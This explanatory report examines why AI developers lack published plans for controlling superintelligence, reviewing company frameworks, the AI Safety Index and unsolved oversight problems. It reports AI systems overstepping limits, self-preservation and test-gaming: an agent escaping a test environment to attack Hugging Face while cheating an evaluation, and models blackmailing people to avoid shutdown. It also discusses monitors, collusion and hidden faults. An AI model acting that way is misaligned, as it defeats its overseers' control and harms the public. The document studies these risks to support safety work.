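# Why an Honest Superintelligence Safety Plan Would Expose Unsolved Alignment Problems

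## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but several companies say they are trying to, and some of their leaders expect to succeed soon. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the company might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Many researchers worry that people could permanently lose control of such a system, and heads of the leading companies have voiced the same worry.

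As far as outsiders can tell, no company in that position has published an account of how it means to stay in control, though one would expect it to. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence sheets for both Anthropic and OpenAI record "no explicit strategy" for aligning or controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. Five days after that cut-off, OpenAI published what it called a plan. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that powerful systems must stay under human control and that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, but they did not explain how the control would work.

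Companies may keep quiet about how they would make superintelligence safe because nobody knows how to do it. An honest plan would then be a list of unsolved problems, which no company wants to publish. Parts of this explanation are hard to deny, but it combines a claim about the technology with a claim about why companies keep quiet, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Alignment and control

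In this report, a developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check it. Most of the difficulty comes from the cases nobody can check. A standard way to align a language model is to have people rate its outputs and then train it towards the outputs they rate highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) acknowledges that this method only works if people can judge the outputs accurately. For example, nobody can easily tell whether a model has found every flaw in a large codebase, so a model trained on such tasks might learn to produce answers its evaluators want to hear. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard to judge unaided.

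Control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever it is trying to do. A system can be under control without being aligned, as when a badly aligned model runs on an isolated machine and its operator can cut the power. If a well-aligned model runs a national electricity grid and nobody can switch it off, people don't control it, even if it never does any harm.

People can lose control of a system because it misunderstands its task. Suppose a firm asks an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own, over many steps) to clear out old customer records. The agent takes "old" to mean any record that nobody has opened this year, and deletes half the live accounts. In a milder case, OpenAI reported in 2022 that its early InstructGPT models sometimes failed to follow simple instructions. Such mistakes should become rarer as models improve, because understanding instructions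 is a capability.

People can also lose control of a system that understands the task well but pursues something else, and with a superintelligence this is the failure that matters most. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing it, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Fortune (2026) described this as an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation. That is hard to attribute to confusion about instructions, because cheating on a test requires a fair understanding of it. A news report cannot establish what happened inside the models, but the argument does not require them to have desires in the human sense. The agent steered towards an outcome that its testers had not asked for, and greater capability would have made it better at reaching that outcome.

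### Four kinds of document

Developers publish a lot about safety, and some of the disagreement over whether they "have a plan" arises because people use the word "plan" for several kinds of document.

An end-to-end plan covers every step from today's models to a superintelligence that is in use and safe. If the plan includes a handover (giving AI systems lasting authority over decisions that people can no longer take back), it has to cover when that happens and on what evidence. The fullest recent example comes from outside the AI companies. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Thomas Larsen and colleagues describe a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Supplements cover verification, security and the assumptions behind the plan. Some of the figures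 are specific enough for critics to dispute, such as the estimate, relayed in the essay *Introducing Plan A*, that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. But Larsen and colleagues file their alignment roadmap under "speculative analysis", and the AI Futures Project calls the whole plan "the least bad plan we currently know of".

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when they reach certain thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a matching standard. The rule sets when OpenAI needs those safeguards but not what they should be, so a company could follow it fully without any idea of what safeguards would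 be sufficient against a superintelligence.

A research agenda sets out the technical questions a group intends to work on and the approaches it favours. Google DeepMind published a long one in April 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) summarises it as an incremental approach in which researchers make the methods work on today's best models, then check them again at each new level of capability. DeepMind's researchers named four areas of risk and addressed two of them, misuse and misalignment. They called the document "a roadmap rather than a solution" and identified large unsolved problems, including how to make interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) work at scale.

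A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, researchers have so far produced mostly sketches and templates. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built one around "cyber inability", arguing that the model is safe to release because it lacks the skill to mount a serious cyberattack. That argument may work for a present-day model, but it is useless for a superintelligence, which by definition has the skill. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also warns of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. It objects that much of the AI work begins only at deployment, whereas engineers in other industries start building the case at the design stage.

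An end-to-end plan has to describe how a developer gets from the last model it can vouch for to a system far beyond its staff's ability to check. A developer could have a framework, an agenda and a safety case for every model it sells and still lack such a plan. The framework would set when new safeguards are required, the agenda would list the questions someone has to answer before those safeguards can exist, and each safety case would cover one model in one setting. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index show the same gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got B-, C+ and C for their safety frameworks, but D+, D+ and D for existential safety, which covers strategies for keeping control of systems that match or exceed people. Even those grades overstate the quality of their planning, since reviewers put the three ahead of the rest only for their research and their support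 of outside researchers.

### The 2022 challenge

The demand that developers publish plans goes back at least to 2022. That August, OpenAI posted the approach already quoted, which was to train models on human feedback, then train models that help people evaluate other models, and finally train models that do alignment research themselves. The last stage is called automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to work out how to align more capable ones. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote in the post that there was "no known indefinitely scalable solution to the alignment problem", and they ended with a list of limitations. The most serious was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if badly aligned, in which case the company would get little help from its own systems.

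By the strict definition above, this was closer to a plan for getting a plan than an end-to-end plan. It still drew praise from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, thought the approach was wrong. They summed it up as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". In early December 2022 their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up their view in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. He wrote that OpenAI deserved strong support for having a plan and stating it, and that Anthropic and DeepMind should now do the same. Each company's plan could branch where the company expected to learn something later, and the company could keep the sensitive parts vague.

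MIRI valued a written plan mainly because writing one forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that new evidence has undercut another, and not because it expected events to follow the plan. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, had no plan, even a secret one, though MIRI had not shown either company a draft. Soares guessed that individuals inside each company had plans or pieces of plans, but that the organisation had never agreed on one. A commenter on the post leaned towards Soares's view and would have been very surprised if either company had done very little strategic thinking. Outsiders could not tell which of these was true, which was a large part of the case for publishing plans.

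Yudkowsky and Soares have since stopped looking to the companies for a plan. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website of their book, calls for a globally coordinated halt to the race and would deny AI developers any veto over it. Others still make the original demand. Larsen and colleagues wrote in *AI 2040* that the industry "has no remotely adequate plan", and asked critics to compare the plan in *AI 2040* with the best existing plan they could find.

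### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. No developer knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. A developer that writes a candid end-to-end plan has to state what each step relies on and how well the evidence supports it.
3. So a candid plan would list open problems and untested assumptions.
4. Publishing such a list is costly.
5. So developers publish vague plans or none, and this explains the missing plans better than secrecy or legal liability does.

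An open problem is a technical question that a plan depends on and that nobody has answered. An untested assumption is something a plan needs to be true but for which there is no direct evidence yet. In OpenAI's 2022 post, how to align a system whose work people cannot judge was an open problem. OpenAI's belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it was an untested assumption. OpenAI had found that people spotted 50% more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments on them, but that result did not test how well people evaluate alignment research.

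Step 1 is a factual claim, and developers have made it themselves. In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote for OpenAI, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Whether that is still true is a technical question. Step 2 is close to a definition of candour, but it also depends on how detailed the plan is. The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals don't hold up when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they work. An author who stays vague may therefore never find the problems that an honest plan would report.

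Step 3 follows from the two before it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, then at least one step of any plan relies on something nobody has established, and a candid author has to say which. These steps do not establish how bad the resulting list would look. Engineers often start work with open questions, and a plan with two well-understood gaps differs from one with a gap at every stage. How much the list would harm a developer depends on which kind of plan the developer has.

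Step 4 is the least secure. Economists who model disclosure have reasons to expect that silence can hurt a firm more than bad news does, and AI companies have been willing to alarm the public. By September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) was asking what the two companies had to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. But a general warning is less risky for a company than an itemised one, because it does not tie a particular gap to a particular product or date. The essay *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* complains that companies publish alignment roadmaps without ever conceding in them that the plan is bad. The writer could respect a developer that admitted its plan might well kill everyone and argued that its rivals would do worse, but knew of nobody working directly on superintelligence who had said so in that role.

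Step 5 is a claim about motives, and it can be false even if step 3 is true. A developer with no idea how to control a superintelligence, whose candid plan would be a long list of gaps, might publish nothing because its lawyers forbid it, or because the few parts that work would give away trade secrets. It might be stuck where Soares guessed Anthropic and DeepMind were in 2022, with several half-plans and no agreement among them. Or its leaders might believe, as *AI 2040* has it, that they can figure out control "on the fly", so nobody has written an embarrassing list to hide. All of these cases fit steps 1 to 3, but in none of them is the developer silent because admitting ignorance would hurt it. Establishing step 5 would require finding behaviour that we would expect if developers feared candour, but not under the other explanations.

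## What developers have published about controlling superintelligence

Readers can find gaps in developers' safety documents by checking how capable a system each one covers and where it stops describing methods.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is more than 100 pages long and covers AI only up to a level it calls Exceptional AGI. A system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It would write software about as well as the best programmer in a hundred, while a superintelligence would be far better than the best programmer alive. The paper leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" to future work. Shah and colleagues don't expect AI to stop at Exceptional AGI. They see no fundamental barrier that would hold it at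 human ability, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030.

Below that limit, developers' plans are fairly specific. One proposal for scalable oversight is to have two copies of the model look for flaws in each other's answers while a human judges. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other should point it out, and the judge can penalise the first. The developer would also search for unusual inputs that make the model behave badly, and train on those. A second set of measures is designed on the assumption that the training has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee it does not trust, restricts what the model can reach, logs what it does, and runs a cheap monitor that passes suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive one.

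Shah and colleagues also assess how far these measures could support a safety case. Today a developer can argue that its model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but they expect that argument to stop working soon. A developer could instead argue that it would notice harmful behaviour in time, but this holds only if the AI systems doing the monitoring don't collude with the one they watch. It could appeal to how it trained the model, but nobody knows how to show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. Or it could understand the finished model well enough to certify it, but Shah and colleagues write that the field is "currently far from any such safety case". A developer could not claim that a superintelligence was incapable of severe harm, and the monitoring argument would be much weaker if the monitors were less capable than the system they watched.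 That would leave the arguments based on training and on understanding the model, and researchers cannot yet complete either.

The paper leaves more powerful systems for later because it assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. On that assumption, a developer can work incrementally, which is sensible engineering, so the gap in the paper need not come from embarrassment. But the assumption puts no limit on how fast computing power and research effort grow. The paper also treats it as plausible that AI systems will automate research and set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people very little calendar time to notice and react. The postponed problems might then arrive only months after the ones the paper addresses.

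DeepMind has published newer material, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed this paper as the company's detailed research agenda. In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to more practical goals. Version 3.1 of the company's safety framework, from April 2026, treats a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation as early warning signs. If a model shows these signs and using it internally looks unacceptably risky, DeepMind will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These documents give more detail on how DeepMind handles its next few models, but according to the Institute, they do not extend the plan to superintelligence.

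### OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, online by early March 2025, mentions superintelligence. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one carefully and learn from it. OpenAI therefore prefers small, tested steps to "working backward from hypothetical end states".

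An end-to-end plan has to work backward from an end state, at least in part, so OpenAI's lack of one looks like a policy choice as well as an omission. A company could sincerely believe that long-range plans for AI are worthless, and it could also find that belief convenient. The text doesn't show which is true of OpenAI.

Most of the document sets out five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. OpenAI gives concrete examples for present-day models, including tests by outside experts before release and continuous monitoring afterwards. It says much less about superintelligence. It believes that people can use more intelligent models to align superintelligence, but calls this "not yet proven". As evidence, it cites its earlier work on AI-written criticism and a newer result in which the reasoning model o1 helped improve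 its own alignment. OpenAI says people must still be able to step in and deactivate AI systems that can copy themselves or change their objectives, and it lists remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes as safeguards. It does not explain how to contain a system that understands the safeguards better than the people who designed them.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* compared the document to a 1997 Mobil advertisement that stressed how much scientists had yet to learn about global warming. MIRI thought OpenAI was right to admit uncertainty but wrong to treat it as permission to keep racing. It also complained that OpenAI had left out problems the company had acknowledged elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that OpenAI's approach assumes AI can remain a "mere tool" which people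 direct indefinitely. This is the more damaging criticism, because a document that takes human direction for granted assumes what a control plan is supposed to secure.

OpenAI's most recent proposals are about when to stop. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the company published a new safety framework covering a frontier model's whole life cycle on 18 November 2026. Four days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits to training, measured partly by perplexity. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is the average surprise per token:

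log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction, which Pachocki treats as a rough guide to general intelligence. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what those capabilities will be, and he expects the main current ways of auditing alignment to work less well by then. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts.

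Few passages from any developer tie a measured level of capability so directly to a method that does not exist yet. Davidmanheim points out that the measure is flawed because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total surprise score of 700 on the same passage. A model whose developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one whose developer splits it into 1,400 scores 0.50 and appears to be far past the limit, although it predicts the passage no better. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any such limit. Developers could avoid this by measuring surprise per character, and Pachocki did say that the limits should use other measurements too.

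On 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under its two principles, developers should accept evolving limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people, and should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold lies, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy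 (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Its proposal also makes a concession missing from its earlier documents. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the proposal's warning that, even if developers built a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If that is right, solving alignment would not complete a control plan, and OpenAI would need a further step that it has not described. Like the Preparedness Framework, the proposal calls for sufficient safeguards without saying what they would be.

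### Anthropic

Anthropic has published its thinking in more documents than its rivals have, and no single one serves as the plan. The oldest, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), describes an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic scenario, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be. MIRI had suggested a few months earlier that companies write plans with branches, and this was a step towards one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic divided its research among six areas, including interpretability, scalable oversight, and process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself.

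Later documents concentrate on catching faults. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, set a goal of building interpretability tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". That would be a large advance, but a developer might still lose control of a superintelligence because of a problem the tools missed. Sam Bowman's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, from the same year, proposes testing continually and relying on several overlapping safety mechanisms. No single mechanism then has to be perfect, but the approach suits systems whose faults show up in tests.

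Anthropic recognises in its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that a sufficiently capable system might hide its faults. For automated AI research, the April 2026 version commits Anthropic to collecting logs of all critical development work in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But in the policy Anthropic also expects the AI systems it is trying to check to do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and these systems may be good at deception and at obscuring evidence.

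The policy also provides for Frontier Risk Roadmaps, which go unredacted to the board and every full-time employee. The word "unredacted" suggests that outsiders see less, so Anthropic's staff may know of more planning than the public record shows. A thin public record is therefore weak evidence that the company has no plan.

Amodei's two essays from autumn 2026 are the nearest thing to a recent statement of strategy from Anthropic's leadership. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater capabilities could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

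1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

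Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with evaluators. Amodei wanted developers to spend the time gained from a slowdown on alignment. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong. He thought that an extra year or two of this work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The rest of the proposal depends on this claim about how productive alignment research will be.

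*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on self-improvement. The legislation would bar developers from using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ, and let an authorised regulator extend the wait. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

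The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. After Amodei's follow-up, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed to 85. He supposed for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models once self-improvement took off, so waiting periods of 14 days each would add up to 84 days.

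Amodei called the 14 days a first small step and an experiment, so the number may matter less than his reason for expecting things to go well. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A reader would want to know what evidence could change the company's mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without trying to argue for it.

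### The other companies

The remaining developers have published much less. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company was pursuing "personal superintelligence" and would need to be rigorous about the risks. Meta's framework of April 2026 added loss of control as a risk category, with two scenarios in which control mechanisms fail. The framework also mentions models that acquire resources or copy themselves out of the company's systems, but Meta makes no binding promise to test for or reduce those dangers.

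xAI's framework dates from August 2025. It sets numerical thresholds for a few serious risks, and xAI commits to shutting a system down fully until it has a more targeted response. Shutting a system down is possible only while people still control it, so the commitment does not help with the case that matters most here.

The Future of Life Institute found no public strategy for controlling superintelligence from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. Its reviewers thought that Alibaba and DeepSeek were leaving the matter to the Chinese government, which they described as "complete passivity". They noted that Mistral's leaders play down the risk and sometimes dismiss it. If those leaders mean what they say, Mistral is silent because it sees no need for a plan, rather than because it is afraid to be candid.

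Z.ai, another Chinese developer, told the Institute that it has an internal strategy but has not published one, and that the solutions were still very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check whether the strategy is any good, but if it exists, at least one company without a published plan has an internal one.

Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence. Its brief launch statement promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but described no method. The Institute does not grade the company.

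### The AI Safety Index

Of the sources cited here, only the Future of Life Institute has compared these companies on a common standard. Its July 2026 index covers nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas. Four of the indicators determine the existential safety grade: the company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. The table shows what the Institute recorded on the first three. The Institute counted only papers from 2023 onward that are relevant to extreme risks.

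| Company | Published strategy for control | Monitoring of internal use | Safety papers to May 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None explicit | Promises tied to automated AI research | 46 | D+ |
| OpenAI | None explicit | Public plan, in operation | 28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | None explicit | Extra safeguards if risk is unacceptable | 40 | D |
| Meta | None | Risk reports on internal use | 9 | F |
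| xAI | None | No public plan | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | None public; reports an internal one | No public plan; describes some measures | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None public | No public plan | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek | None public | No public plan | 0 | F |
| Mistral | None public | No public plan | 0 | F |

The Institute also looked for quantitative safety plans, meaning plans that put numerical bounds on the risk that control or alignment fails. For instance, a developer might argue that its monitors would miss no more than one sabotage attempt in a million, and show the tests behind that figure. The Institute found no such public plan at any of the nine companies. It had also found none a year earlier, in 2025.

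The grades warrant caution. The Institute is an advocacy organisation that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and an indicator elsewhere in its index rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Several of the seven reviewers campaign on the subject, including David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth group that lobbies for AI regulation. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the others. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey, so the reviewers had only public material on them. That cannot fully explain the low grades, though, because Meta and Z.ai did answer and still got an F.

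The marking standard is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the grades as evidence of vagueness, because it makes them depend on how much a company knows as well as how much it is willing to say. The Institute says a company should ideally have a detailed research agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no company can meet that standard, however open it is. A developer that published a complete and honest list of what it did not know might still get a poor grade for strategy.

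The evidence sheets are more useful because a reader can check them against the documents. The finding that no company had an explicit strategy does not depend on the reviewers' opinions about risk, but its cut-off of 3 June 2026 came before OpenAI's June plan, both of Amodei's essays and the November proposals. Nothing known about those later documents overturns the finding. They add rules about pace, access and stopping points, but their most concrete statement on control itself is Pachocki's request for a monitoring method that nobody has.

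### Where the detail runs out

The documents get less specific about methods as the systems they discuss get more capable. OpenAI describes in detail how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. One of its strongest models, set to its maximum reasoning effort, reads each agent's full conversation history, including its private reasoning and every tool call, and alerts the company to anything that may break its rules or go against the user's wishes. For a system at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, DeepMind's researchers name the techniques they would use and say which are immature. On controlling a superintelligence, OpenAI states a belief that it calls unproven, and DeepMind has deferred the question.

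The most exact figures in the record come from late 2026 and concern very advanced AI. They are a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 and waiting periods of 14 days or 60 to 90 days. Figures like these would help hold a developer to a slowdown, but they don't settle how to control such a system. A developer can choose a waiting period without knowing what its researchers will discover during it.

Developers' published plans for controlling superintelligence have hardly become more specific, even though the companies themselves say it is now close. OpenAI's 2022 post set out three stages in order, whereas the 2025 document offers principles and the November 2026 proposal offers conditions. DeepMind's paper was more than a year old when the Institute listed it as the company's detailed agenda. Some vagueness is normal in plans for a technology that does not yet exist, but if distance were the whole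 explanation, the plans should have become more specific as superintelligence got closer.

This could mean that developers know how to control a superintelligence and won't say, or that they don't know. *AI 2040* is some evidence that they don't know, because its alignment roadmap is speculative too, even though the AI Futures Project has no models to sell or shareholders to reassure.

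## Does anyone know how to control a superintelligence?

When people say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, they may mean that nobody has solved the problem yet, that nobody knows whether it has a solution, or that it has none. The argument about missing plans depends only on the first claim, which is the weakest. Even if engineers at some company were going to find a method in 2028, a plan the company wrote in 2026 would be missing it.

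Researchers repeatedly cite four open problems when explaining why there is no known method for controlling a superintelligence. People need a way to judge work that is too hard for them or, failing that, a reason to expect that good behaviour on work they can judge will carry over to the rest. Training can teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards, which looks like good behaviour until the grader rewards something else. And nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough to tell whether it has learned to behave well or only to satisfy the grader. Fully solving one problem might make up for not solving another. For instance, a developer that could read a model's aims directly would worry much less about how it graded the model.

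### Judging work that is too hard to judge

Debate is the best-known attempt to train models on work that people can't judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018, and DeepMind has proposed a version in which two copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Training rewards the copy that the human judge favours, so both should learn to make arguments that withstand criticism.

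Suppose the question is whether a 100,000-line program has a security flaw. No judge can read all of it, but if one copy says a particular line is flawed and the other disagrees, the judge only has to check a few lines around it. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In an idealised version with perfect debaters, Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time could settle any question in the class PSPACE. Mathematicians believe this class is far larger than NP, which the same judge could settle by checking answers directly.

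In experiments, debate between AI models has helped most when the judge lacks information rather than skill. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story, and asked a judge who couldn't see the story to choose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, against 60% without one. Judges that were themselves language models were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. But the debaters could settle a point by quoting the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried harder cases the same year, with weaker models judging stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Judges did better with debate than when a single model argued for a randomly assigned answer, but the results were mixed when debate was compared with letting the judge answer alone.

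In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight succeeds as the system being overseen grows more capable than its overseer. They modelled oversight as a contest between the two, with ratings like those of chess players. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess makes the stronger player about a ten-to-one favourite, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate but 10% of the time when it had to spot a backdoor hidden in code.

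Jan Leike co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 post and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had focused its scalable oversight research on "hard fuzzy tasks" for a good part of 2025 without making much progress. A fuzzy task has no clear right answer, like deciding which of several research ideas deserves a year's work. Leike didn't really know why the research had stalled. The team's best guess was that extra reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which it had trusted answers, so its techniques couldn't improve the results.

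This guess points to a general difficulty with testing oversight methods, which is that researchers can score a method only on questions that somebody can already answer. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic scalable oversight has worked better than he expected, although researchers have put less effort into it than he hoped. That is encouraging for models slightly ahead of their judges. But nobody has shown that the methods work when the judge cannot follow the decisive argument, and Greenblatt expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond people.

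### Whether good behaviour carries over to work nobody can check

A developer could instead train the model to behave well on tasks people can check, and rely on it to behave the same way on the hardest tasks without trying to judge that work.

Many different rules produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known examples of programs that looked fine on their training cases but had learned the wrong rule. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. In the other, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

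Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised an experiment for this problem in 2023. People supervising a superintelligence would be weak teachers with a strong student, so the researchers had a small model label the training data for a larger one. They measured how much of the difference between the two the student made up:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

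If the teacher gets 60% right and the student would reach 90% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copies its teacher's mistakes recovers none of it. With one adjustment to the training, GPT-4 taught by a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The results were much worse on predicting which answers people prefer, the task most like real alignment training, where plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

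It is good news that a student model can work out what its teacher meant. But GPT-4, the student, had already read a lot of human writing about the kinds of questions it was answering. A superintelligence working on something no human understands would have no such writing to draw on.

The best evidence that good behaviour spreads comes from commercial models. Anthropic uses automated auditing, in which one AI system uses awkward scenarios to try to make the model misbehave and another judges the transcript. Leike wrote that, by this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was more aligned than Sonnet 4.5 (September), which was a lot more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. A modest amount of extra training material also reduced "agentic misalignment", in which an agent turns against the people it works for, to roughly zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Earlier models, for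 example, had blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, gave Transformer a reason to expect results like these. Models first learn from huge quantities of human text, so they already have a fair understanding of human values before alignment training starts. That removes one old worry, that developers would have to teach values from scratch by trial and error.

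All of this progress happened where researchers could still read a model's output and judge its quality. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode". Once people often don't understand what models are doing, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. A commenter on his post thought that human writing would also be less of a guide by then. People write both proofs and explanations of them, so a model can learn how proving things, which is easy to check, relates to explaining them, which is harder to check, but only up to the level that people reach. Superhuman results in mathematics wouldn't settle whether people can control a superintelligence either, because a computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found.

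### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

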